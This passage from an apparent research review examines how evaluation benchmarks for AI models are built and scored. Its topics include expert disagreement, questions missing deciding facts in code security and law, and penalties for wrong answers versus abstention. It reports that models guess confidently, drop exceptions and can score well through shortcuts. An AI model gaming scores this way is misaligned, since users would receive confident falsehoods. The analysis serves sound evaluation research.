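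That is a large improvement, and many of the earlier disagreements evidently came from the instructions. But the people who relabelled the texts had also written the new rules and had seen the texts before, and nobody relabelled them under the old rules for comparison. A rule can also produce agreement without making the labels better. Nakamura and colleagues warn that coding every unclear text as "no" may raise agreement while lowering validity. A builder could get perfect agreement on the café call with a rule that speakerphone calls are never confidential, but that rule wouldn't bind a court.

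They also found that disagreement among language models is a cheap way to locate items that people dispute. They ran 13 models on the same texts. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, two models picked at random would give different labels 7.5 percent of the time for texts on which all three people agreed, and 25 percent of the time for texts on which the people disagreed. A builder with a small budget could therefore collect one expert label per item and send the items on which the models disagree to a second expert.

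### What adjudication changes

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) examines which disagreements people can settle through discussion. Crowd workers discussed their conflicting labels on one objective and one subjective task. Whether they reached agreement depended on how far apart they had started and why, and on how much and how well they discussed the case. Discussion can also make answers more accurate when the task has a correct answer.

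A later study looked at specialists instead of crowd workers. These specialists classify the stages of sleep from recordings of patients. The study covered 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases, according to the University of Waterloo. Some disagreements persisted after adjudication, but the process could significantly change measurements that affect a patient's treatment (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*). Adjudication can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't make everyone agree.

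The discussion is worth keeping as well. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) reports a study of ten non-specialist eye-care professionals who were told which difficult cases they had labelled wrongly. Those who also read the experts' discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who didn't. A stored discussion could likewise help the next arbiter, or a user who wants to challenge the answer key.

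An arbiter who sees only disputed items can't correct mistakes that annotators share. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found a partial remedy. They divided chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections into short sections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked factual errors, and so did GPT-5. Adjudicators then reviewed 834 sections, and in nearly all of them annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Some adjudicators were medical experts, who first judged each section on their own, then revised their judgment after reading the comments from annotators and GPT-5. Others were fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence.

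The annotators had missed many errors. Before adjudication, the key contained only the 1,339 sections on which they all agreed, and they had found an error in just six. Only 2 percent of the errors GPT-5 reported counted as real under that key, so a builder who trusted it would have dismissed GPT-5 as useless. The figure was 90 percent once the key included the medical experts' decisions.

The new key has its own problems because GPT-5's reports helped decide which sections the experts looked at, and the experts read GPT-5's comments before their final judgment. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but wrong comment could have swayed the experts. No group of experts made a final judgment without seeing the comments, so the size of this effect is unknown. Planting a few persuasive false comments would be a simple way to measure it.

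Adjudicators also disagreed with each other. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they reached different conclusions in 22 of 114 cases (19 percent). Two fact-checkers differed in 66 of 203 cases (33 percent). A single adjudicator's decision is better informed than a first label, but a second adjudicator would often overturn it.

Chen and Zhang (2023) propose choosing a remedy for each item. Their annotation tool gives each item one score for ambiguity and another for disagreement. The builder collects more context for the most ambiguous items and sends the most disputed ones to a discussion that produces new guidelines. This fits the evidence from HealthBench and the human rights cases better than sending everything to an arbiter. For example, if a question doesn't name the state, an arbiter can only guess which one the user meant.

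### A test for one shared truth

A builder would like to know in advance whether a task has one right answer per item or several defensible ones. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical test. It requires annotators to label items, explain their labels and later judge whether everyone's labels and explanations are valid. The test then asks what determines whether a judge accepts a label:

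log-odds of acceptance = average + labeller + judge + item + pair

The "labeller" term is high for people whose labels judges tend to accept, and the "judge" term is high for people who accept almost anything. The "item" term is low for items on which judges reject many labels, whoever wrote them. The "pair" term shows whether a particular judge accepts a particular labeller's labels more often than the other terms predict.

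Suppose four lawyers label a hundred recorded calls as confidential or not. If they share one standard and some calls are difficult, they will reject each other's labels on the same difficult calls, and the item term will vary most. California's courts were once divided between two tests for confidentiality. If two of the lawyers use one test and two use the other, each will accept the labels of the lawyer who uses the same test and reject many of the others', so the pair term will vary a lot.

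Chew and colleagues applied the test to the LeWiDi dataset on whether one statement follows from another, whose four annotators had reviewed all the labels two months after the first round. This is how much each term varied:

| Term | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pair | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

They conclude that the task fits several individual truths better than one shared truth, but the numbers don't support this well. By their own criteria, a task with individual truths should have labeller and pair variances far above the item variance, and here both are far below it. A task with one shared truth should have an item variance far above all the others, and this one doesn't because the judges differed so much in strictness. But a strict judge may have the same idea of the right answer as a lenient one and simply demand a better explanation. The pair term is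 the best evidence of different standards, and it makes up about a tenth of the total.

Chew and colleagues also rely on a second analysis, in which a label counts as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. Annotators differed a lot in how often they rejected their own labels, and they did so less often on ambiguous items than on clear ones. This suggests that people can hold stable but different views of an ambiguous sentence. They call the test evidence, not proof, since two annotators could also agree because they share a bad habit. With only four annotators, one unusual person can change the result. The method is still worth using on legal or medical items, where nobody has yet reported such a test, but it needs more judges.

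### Two experiments that would settle more

The most informative missing measurement is how often experts change their own answers when they grade the same cases again. Suppose two physicians disagree on 22 of 100 cases, and each regrades all 100 some months later. If each changes about 22 answers, they disagree with each other no more than with their own earlier answers. Their disagreement is noise, and the builder can average it out by collecting more labels. If each changes only two or three, their differences are stable.

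The little evidence available suggests that noise can cause much of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite two studies of breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells. In one, pathologists' agreement was 48 percent. In the other, pathologists who looked at the same biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. The studies may not have measured agreement in the same way, but the figures suggest that few of the disagreements reflect stable differences of opinion. In the European law study, too, one student's second set of labels for if-then rules matched the first no better than chance. By contrast, the four annotators in Chew and colleagues' data mostly stood by their labels, and the model estimates that a typical annotator rejected about 7 percent. They had an easier task, though, because they reviewed a written explanation instead of labelling the item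 afresh.

The other experiment would randomly assign experts to receive a missing fact. A builder could take questions that omit something important, such as the user's state or allergies, and give half the experts a version that includes it and the other half a version with an irrelevant detail of the same length. If the experts with the important fact disagree less among themselves, missing information was a cause of the disagreement. HealthBench's 28.0 and 13.2 percent can't establish this because they come from different questions.

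Both experiments could use the same few hundred items, but neither would distinguish a repeated mistake from a stable point of view. A lawyer who has forgotten California's rule will give the same wrong answer every time. The builder can find such errors by showing both sides the legal authority and asking again. The lawyer who forgot the rule will change the answer after reading § 632, whereas two lawyers who disagree about the café call have probably both read it already.

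## Whether a question can be narrowed until it has one answer

If experts disagree because a question leaves out a fact, the builder can add that fact. "May I secretly record a call to my doctor?" has no single answer, but if the question states that both people are in Los Angeles, the answer is no. Defenders of a single answer key would treat most claims with exceptions this way and keep adding facts until only one answer is right.

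Critics reply that the test should measure whether a model notices what the answer depends on, and a narrowed question already supplies those facts. A model that tells every caller that recording is fine might still get the Los Angeles question right, because the place name is a strong hint. People who ask a chatbot about the law often don't know which facts matter, so they need a model that doesn't need the hint.

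Software security has the best evidence on this dispute, because researchers there spent years grading models on questions that left out the deciding fact.

### Code that is unsafe only for some callers

A program consists largely of functions, which are named blocks of code that other parts of the program call and pass values to. Here is a short one in the language C:

```
int slice_size(int total, int num_splits) {
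    return total / num_splits;
}
```

If another part of the program calls this function with `num_splits` set to zero, the program divides by zero and crashes, so an attacker who can choose that number can shut the program down. But if every caller first checks that the number isn't zero, the crash can't happen. The function's own code doesn't show whether they all do.

The example simplifies a real flaw in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) use that flaw to introduce a problem across research on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning. Of the 81 papers they surveyed, 88 percent gave a model a single function and asked whether it was vulnerable.

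To find out how often that question has an answer, they drew 100 random functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three popular datasets. Two of the researchers independently read the patch behind each label and decided whether the function had caused a vulnerability, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. The work took more than 150 hours.

They judged 146 of the 300 labels wrong and couldn't decide on three. Most of the errors arose because the datasets' builders had labelled every function changed by a vulnerability fix as vulnerable. Repairing one function can mean adjusting all the functions that call it, and such changes explain 71 of the wrong labels. More careful checking would fix these errors, which have nothing to do with exceptions.

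The other 151 functions were all vulnerable, but only because of something outside their own code. In 73 cases the vulnerability depended on what another function does, and in 64 it depended on the values the caller passes in. The researchers also tried to invent a program in which each of 90 functions labelled "secure" would be dangerous, and they succeeded for 82.

The result of 151 out of 151 partly reflects a strict standard. A reviewer could reasonably call `slice_size` defective regardless of its caller, because it doesn't check its input. The datasets also contain mostly C code, in which many flaws depend on the exact values a function receives. The reported kappa of 0.96 for this step adds little reassurance, because it can't describe the 151 functions alone. Both researchers gave nearly all of those functions one and the same label, which would make kappa close to zero.

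### High scores without enough information

If the questions can't be answered, models should do badly on them, but published systems had scored well. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurred in a function, ignoring word order. The table gives F1 scores for the label "vulnerable". The last column is calculated from the share of functions with that label in each dataset.

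| Dataset | Best published system | Word counts only | Always "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The word-count classifier came close to the best system on BigVul without seeing what the code does. Its result on Devign is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly half the functions are labeled "vulnerable" and a system that always gives that answer beats the classifier. The shortcut failed on DiverseVul. The experiment proves that a shortcut exists in at least one dataset, but Risse and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the published systems used it. Still, a builder can't assume that systems will score low when a question leaves out a fact needed to answer it.

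### Adding the surrounding code

The defender would fix this by supplying the missing code. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for three cleaner datasets by collecting each target function's callers, the functions it calls and the global variables it uses. Half of the test functions were vulnerable, so guessing would score 50 percent.

Adding this material after the function made two small models worse on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. But the test put this remedy at a disadvantage, because the function and its context together had to fit into 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which often left little room for context.

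A more elaborate system reached 67.8 percent on the PrimeVul dataset, compared with 56.7 percent for the better of the small models given the function alone. GPT-4.1 summarised the surrounding code and picked out the relevant parts, and a larger model learned from written explanations of why each function was vulnerable or safe. Most of the gain came from the explanations. Accuracy fell by 15.2 points without them, but by only 2.4 without the step that selects context. All these models are old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones could do with the same code. They do show that a model may not use the deciding fact even when the question contains it.

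### Grading what an agent looks up

An AI agent that can open files can search for context itself, so the builder doesn't need to choose it. *VULCONTEXTBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grades that search. The agent gets a project's code and one change to it, then must decide whether the change introduces a vulnerability and cite the code that supports its verdict. The researchers checked each project's history and kept 111 of 307 candidate changes. The answer key lists 464 relevant blocks of code for those changes.

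| Model | Relevant code opened | Relevant code cited | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4% | 13.6% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.7% | 32.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8% | 33.6% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.3% | 12.9% | 46.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.1% | 8.9% | 17.1% |

Every model opened most of the relevant code but cited less than half of what it had opened. The verdicts are hard to interpret because all 111 changes introduced a vulnerability. An agent that always reported a vulnerability would score 100 percent, so the last column may mostly measure how readily a model reports one.

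The citations are more informative, though they understate what the agents understood. The blocks in the answer key are mostly whole functions and average 29 lines, so an agent that cites only the crucial lines loses credit. GPT-5.5 cited 50 percent of the lines that the later fix changed.

The agents were weakest at citing the code that matters most to this dispute. On average they cited 62 percent of the code that introduced the flaw, much of which they could see from the start. They cited only 24 percent of the definitions and settings elsewhere in the project that the changed code relied on. An agent has to work out what the answer depends on before it can recognise these definitions and settings as evidence.

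### Asking for the conditions

A benchmark can also keep the single function and ask when it would be vulnerable instead of whether it is. The code of `slice_size` doesn't show whether the function is vulnerable, but it does show that it would be if a caller could pass it zero.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) presents CREED, a system that answers the second question. CREED prompts a language model to state what a function does, what its developer must have assumed, whether each assumption is reasonable, and under what conditions it would fail.

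One of their examples is a sign-in function that returns the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password. The developer presumably assumed this would hide which addresses have accounts. But the function does a slow calculation on the password only if the account exists, so an attacker can learn which ones do by timing the replies.

The researchers tested CREED on 50 functions with recently published vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 compared each finding with the official description and the patch, and the researchers rechecked every match. CREED, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained 39 of the 50 flaws. The same model with extended reasoning and a more general prompt explained 34. For 33 functions, CREED reported the known flaw in the original version but not in the patched one, which suggests that it responded to the flaws themselves.

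The drawback is a longer answer. CREED produced 310 findings, or 7.9 for each known flaw it explained. The researchers checked the first finding for each function and found that 23 matched the known flaw, 14 described other real flaws and 13 were false alarms. In ten of the false alarms, CREED had stated the dangerous condition correctly, but code elsewhere already prevented it. Those ten answers would be wrong under a yes-or-no key but could be accepted under one that stores conditions. Someone would still have to read the rest of the program to find out whether the condition can occur, but they would know which condition to look for.

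### "Passwords should be changed regularly"

Security advice for ordinary organisations has the same problem. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) forbid services from making users change their passwords periodically, but require them to force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

Companies that handle card payments have a different rule, set out in an official answer from the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the industry's standard. If users log in with only a password, the company must either make them change it at least every 90 days or analyse the security of accounts dynamically and adjust access in real time. The rule doesn't apply if the login also requires something else, such as a code from a phone. A second official answer limits password-only logins to systems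 that are outside the area holding card data and offer no way into it, and systems inside that area that are open only to users who have already passed a stronger login.

The two rules differ because they address different risks. The 90-day rule is meant to stop anyone from using a stolen password indefinitely when the theft has gone undetected, according to WithPCI's *If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor for user access*, an unofficial copy of the standard. NIST's exception applies only once there is evidence of compromise. An organisation can follow both rules by adding a second login step or analysing accounts automatically, since the card standard then no longer requires regular password changes.

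A builder can narrow the claim: "Under version 4.0.1 of the card standard, must a company make staff change their passwords every 90 days if they log in with only a password and nothing analyses their accounts?" The answer is yes. But this question contains nearly the whole rule, so a model could answer it without knowing which facts an adviser would have to ask about. The version number also matters, because the council was inviting comments on 4.0.1 in June and July 2026 and may revise it.

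### Korean law with statutes missing

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) directly tests whether models can tell when they lack information needed to answer a legal question. It starts with 22 real consultations from the Korea Legal Aid Corporation in which people asked whether something was allowed. The model receives each question with all the statutes needed to answer it, only some of them, or related statutes that don't answer it.

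The model chooses from four options instead of answering the consultation. One option is always that no further law is needed. If a statute is missing, the correct option names it. The wrong options include statutes that courts have cited alongside the right one but would lead to the opposite conclusion. Varying the statutes and options produced 279 items.

| Model | All statutes supplied | Some supplied | None of the needed ones |
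|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 88.5% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97.3% | 65.1% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 100% | 63.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 99.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 32.7% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 87.8% | 65.4% | 71.5% |

Qwen without reasoning did best when some statutes were missing, but it usually asked for another statute even when it had them all. A benchmark of only incomplete questions would have ranked it first. This error also has little effect on the overall average, because fewer than one in five questions were complete.

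Reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen better on complete items and worse on partly complete ones. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models filled the gaps from memory and became overconfident. The models may also simply have become more likely to choose "no further law is needed", which would produce the same pattern.

The evidence is narrow. All 279 items come from the same 22 consultations, and GPT-5 helped filter them. The models are also at least about a year old.

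Another part of CALRK-Bench supports the case for narrow questions, because it shows that a question with a single answer can still be a hard test of applying the law. Each question describes a court ruling and a later change in the law, then asks which dates for the offence and the trial would have led to the same result. The questions include all the information needed to answer them, yet GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got only 49.3 percent right when the old law applied and 76.7 percent when the new law did.

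### Complete and incomplete pairs

A builder can test both skills by writing each question twice, once with every necessary fact and once without the deciding one:

| Version | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "My doctor and I are both in Los Angeles. May I secretly record our phone appointment?" | No |
| Incomplete | "May I secretly record a phone appointment with my doctor?" | It depends on which state's law applies |

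A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. A model that always gives a definite answer fails the incomplete version, and one that always says "it depends on the state" fails the complete version. Either could get half of the individual questions right without passing a single pair. ConditionalQA created some of its questions by moving a condition into the user's situation, and these already provide material for such pairs.

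The builder should check that the removed fact decides the answer. Li and colleagues ran a similar check on VulContextBench. GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability 27.0 percent of the time when given only the code change, and 75.1 percent when also given the code listed in the key. If the two figures had been close, the listed code would have added little.

A third version can catch models whose answers change with the length of a question. If the builder removes an irrelevant fact from the complete version, such as the doctor's specialty, the answer should stay the same. A model that switches to "it depends" has treated an irrelevant fact as one the answer depends on.

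Like a rubric, a pair covers only what its writer thought of, so the "complete" question may still lack a necessary detail. Even a whole software project can lack one. Two of the 151 vulnerabilities that Risse and colleagues confirmed depended on the computer running the program.

Pairs also don't help with vague terms such as "confidential", because the café call has no deciding fact to remove. Jung and colleagues deliberately left out contested cases, so their results can't show how models handle them.

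The format can also hint that something may be missing. CALRK-Bench always offers "no further law is needed" as an option, which prompts the model to look for a gap, and it lists the statutes that might fill one. Users' questions don't include these hints, so an open question better tests whether a model notices a gap, especially if the builder starts with a question that a real user left incomplete and then writes the complete version. The HealthBench questions that physicians marked as missing information would be a good place to start.

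Finally, testing what a model does after it asks for the missing fact takes a conversation rather than a pair of separate questions. If the user replies "I'm in California, but my doctor is in New York", the model has to work out which state's law governs the call.

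## Which scoring rules reward confident oversimplification

Even if an answer key lists every exception, a model may gain no points for mentioning them. That depends on the scoring rule, the formula that calculates points by comparing a response with the key. ConditionalQA's key included the conditions for each answer, but the highest-scoring systems never stated any conditions.

### Models that leave out exceptions

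Summaries of research show this oversimplification clearly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten language models and checked whether their conclusions were broader than those of the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broader if it dropped a quantity (so that "70 percent of the patients improved" becomes "the drug helps patients"), moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into advice. Dropping the quantity was the most common.

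Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarized the same abstracts, 65 of the summaries contained one, and 80 did when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries by the three Claude models were not significantly broader than the originals. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

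When summarizing full articles, the models had nearly five times the odds of drawing a broad conclusion compared with experts who summarized the same articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. But that comparison covered only GPT models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models that had done best on abstracts. A broader conclusion may also be true, and a change of tense is often harmless, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence supported the broader conclusions.

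Some models misread general statements. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked 28 models which conclusions follow from generics such as "birds fly". Most models either treated the sentence as if it said "all birds fly" or failed to separate what follows by default from what must be true. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about 11 percent on average among models that had scored above 75 percent. The questions used the technical word "defeasibly", which may have caused some of the errors. The models tested are also old.

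Newer models do well when the question itself contains the facts that trigger an exception. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on ethical decisions from medicine, law, finance and national security. For example, doctors must normally be open with patients, but guidance lets them withhold information that would cause serious harm. The models missed a valid exception in 3.5 percent of the relevant responses and invoked one without grounds in 1.3 percent, which suggests a slight lean towards the default rule. However, only 24 of the 107 scenarios tested exceptions, and those results shifted noticeably when the researchers left out one scenario template.

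People who ask whether they may record a call rarely mention whether the other person is blackmailing them, so the model has to raise that exception unprompted. The 3.5 percent figure therefore probably understates how often models omit exceptions from ordinary answers.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Under plain accuracy, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is 10 percent sure of its answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing, so guessing always gives a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this helps explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't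 know" may score below a "fair" answer containing a fabrication.

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the builder therefore sets

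L = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2. By its own formula, a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 0.67. The follow-up by Kalai and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the correct figure of 3. It also points out that a builder can get the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

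School exams have long used a mild version called negative marking. With n options, a wrong answer loses 1/(n − 1) points, so blind guessing scores zero on average. On a four-option question the penalty is 1/3, and answering raises the expected score once confidence exceeds only 25 percent. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested this and other exam schemes on 31 models, and negative marking produced nearly the same ranking as accuracy.

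A larger penalty for wrong answers can change which system ranks first. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares three commercial systems that answer questions from a set of documents, using a penalty of 4. Google's system was the most accurate (96.8 percent, against 94.8 for OpenAI's), but it almost never abstained. OpenAI's gave fewer wrong answers and came first under the penalty, with 0.862 points per question to Google's 0.793. Most of that gap comes from an extra rule against answering questions that the documents didn't cover. Without the rule, OpenAI's system would score about 0.87 and Google's about 0.85. The researchers work for the company behind the third system, which came last on both measures.

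The same incentive exists in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers often makes its confidence less reliable. The paper's method also penalizes the model by its Brier score, the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A model that states 90 percent confidence loses 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong.

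### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, because a model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given. In 2026 they tested this on SimpleQA with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still too little. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

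They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Smaller models may hardly notice the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the same kind of rule to open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Moon also tried adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often they abstained:

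| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With the extra line, t = 0.5 | With the extra line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 versions of small models | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

One extra line changed the small models' behavior far more than raising the threshold did. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold barely affected whether they gave it. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing its confidence against the penalty. Moon didn't test frontier models, and the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold.

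What matters is whether a model abstains on the right questions. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measure this by making the model guess after it abstains. They then combine two rates:

J = share of would-be errors withheld + share of correct answers given − 1

A model that abstains at random has a J of 0, and one that withholds every error and gives every correct answer has a J of 1. When a prompt allowed GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know", it withheld 88 percent of its errors but gave only 47 percent of its correct answers, so J was 0.35. The researchers' own prompt asked for a confidence level, listed some principles of honesty and stated the scoring: 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 0.7. With this prompt, the model withheld 64 percent of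 its errors and gave 81 percent of its correct answers, which raised J to 0.44.

The announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of the prompt's three parts. This seems to conflict with Moon's results, since the threshold in that experiment was the reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that models may respond to whether abstaining earns anything, but not to how much it earns.

### Sure of the rule, silent about the exceptions

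All these tests used questions with one correct answer. Zong and colleagues open their paper with the example of an injured person asking how long they have to sue in their jurisdiction, but their experiments include no such questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) recommends scoring responses as correct, incorrect or abstained, and leaves partial and context-dependent answers as an open problem.

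A penalty for errors discourages a model from answering only if the model assigns some probability to being wrong. Suppose a model was trained on thousands of American websites with the claim that people may record their own calls, and it gives that claim a probability of 99 percent. It will answer "yes" under any penalty below 99. If the answer in the benchmark's key is also "yes", the model loses nothing, and the Brier score rewards its confidence. The scoring doesn't reveal that the model left out California's exception. Abstaining wouldn't help the caller much, because "I don't know" leaves out the state-by-state rules that the model could have given.

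Kalai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a related gap in their definition of an error. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones, the definition doesn't cover the mistake because the prompt doesn't specify the type of phone. In California, the type of phone can decide the case because the rule for mobile phones is stricter.

### One rule in 50 jurisdictions

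A grader can catch omitted exceptions by scoring what a response implies for each jurisdiction. Suppose a rule holds in 40 of 50 jurisdictions, and the question doesn't say which one applies. The grader gives 1 point for each jurisdiction where the response implies the correct verdict, subtracts 4 for each where it implies a wrong one, and gives 0 where it implies none. The score is the average over all 50.

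- "Yes" is right in 40 jurisdictions and wrong in ten, so it earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.
- "It depends" implies no verdict anywhere and also earns 0.
- "Yes, except in these ten", with the correct list, earns 1.

Without the penalty, the flat "yes" would earn 0.8.

This method also gives credit for partial knowledge. "Yes, except in California", where California is one of the ten exceptions, is right in 41 jurisdictions and wrong in nine, so it earns 0.82 − 0.72 = 0.10. A cautious response that correctly says "yes" for 30 jurisdictions and recommends checking local law in the rest earns 0.60.

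Other scoring rules give the same responses very different scores. The soft label is based on one hypothetical expert from each jurisdiction, with 80 percent saying "yes" and 20 percent saying "no". "It depends" counts as an even split. The score is the Manhattan distance from the experts' shares, so lower is better. The rubric gives 5 points for saying that the rule holds in most places, 5 for saying that some places differ, and 10 for listing the ten exceptions correctly. It subtracts 8 for stating the rule without conditions. The response in the last row lists ten exceptions, all of them wrong.

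| Response | Exact match, key "yes" | Exact match, key "it depends" | Soft label (distance) | Rubric | Verdict in each jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.15 | 0 |
| "It depends" | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "Yes, except in these ten" (correct list) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Yes, except in these ten" (wrong list) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

Exact-match scoring gives full marks to the oversimplification if the answer key is "yes", and to a response that tells the user almost nothing if the key is "it depends". The best response fails either way, though a lenient grader might accept it.

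Scoring against the soft label ranks "yes" above "it depends" and gives the correct and incorrect lists of exceptions the same score, because both imply a split of 80 to 20. The rubric scores the correct list highest but gives half marks to the incorrect one, even though that list would misinform people in 20 jurisdictions. A builder could fix this by adding a criterion that deducts points for false exceptions.

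Scoring each jurisdiction also has a weakness, because a fixed penalty lowers the score only slightly when exceptions are rare. If the rule held in 49 of 50 jurisdictions, a flat "yes" would earn 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.90, only 0.10 less than a complete answer. The penalty would have to be 49 to reduce that score to 0. This break-even penalty follows the same formula as before, t / (1 − t), except that t is now the share of jurisdictions where the rule holds instead of the model's confidence. A separate score for the exceptional jurisdictions would expose the omission without such an extreme penalty, because a flat "yes" is wrong in all of them.

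These numbers are only an illustration and count every jurisdiction equally, regardless of population. Suppose the grader weighted by population instead. If 40 percent of people lived in the ten exceptional jurisdictions, the flat "yes" would earn 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. If only 5 percent lived there, it would earn 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

The two kinds of error can also do different amounts of harm. A caller who wrongly believes that recording is legal may go to jail, while one who wrongly believes that it is illegal only loses a recording. A builder could subtract 4 points for the first error and 1 for the second. A flat "no" would then earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, compared with 0.2 − 3.2 = −3 under the original equal penalties. It would still score worse than the flat "yes", because it is wrong in four times as many places.

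Kalai and colleagues (2025) think penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They instead accept any threshold stated explicitly in the prompt. A builder who weights penalties by harm should likewise publish the weights, and report the unweighted score as well.

### How graders treat hedged answers

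A good scoring rule doesn't help if graders mark down every answer that contains a condition. Three language models graded the responses in ContextAdapt, with instructions to place a hedged answer in a middle category worth half a point. This applied even to scenarios that the reference answer described as genuine borderline cases. The value of that category affects which model comes out ahead, as the shares of matching and hedged responses show:

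| Model | Hedged responses | Score if a hedge earns 0 | If it earns half | If it earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.5% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Command A | 11.7% | 85.6% | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 87.6% | 90.8% | 94.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 scores higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash if a hedged answer gets zero or half a point, but lower if a hedged answer gets a full point. Command A scores lower than the much smaller Llama model only if a hedged answer gets zero. All three scoring rules give the same credit to a hedge that names a real condition and one that avoids the question.

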